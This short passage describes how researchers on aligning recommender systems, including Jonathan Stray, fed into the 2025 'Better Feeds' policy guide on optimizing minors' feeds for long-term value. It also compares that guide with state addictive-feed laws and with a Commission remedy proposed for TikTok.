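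Some people who worked on aligning recommenders have since advised legislators. Jonathan Stray, who wrote on the subject with Vendrov and Hadfield-Menell, contributed to *Better Feeds*, a 2025 policy guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute. It recommends that platforms optimize minors' feeds by default for long-term value to the user, and that they measure the effects with long-running experiments. Unlike the state laws on addictive feeds, this would regulate what feeds are optimized for. The Commission's proposed remedy for TikTok is similar, but platforms had been adding survey answers to their rankings since before 2020, so the Commission could have taken the idea from the companies it regulates.
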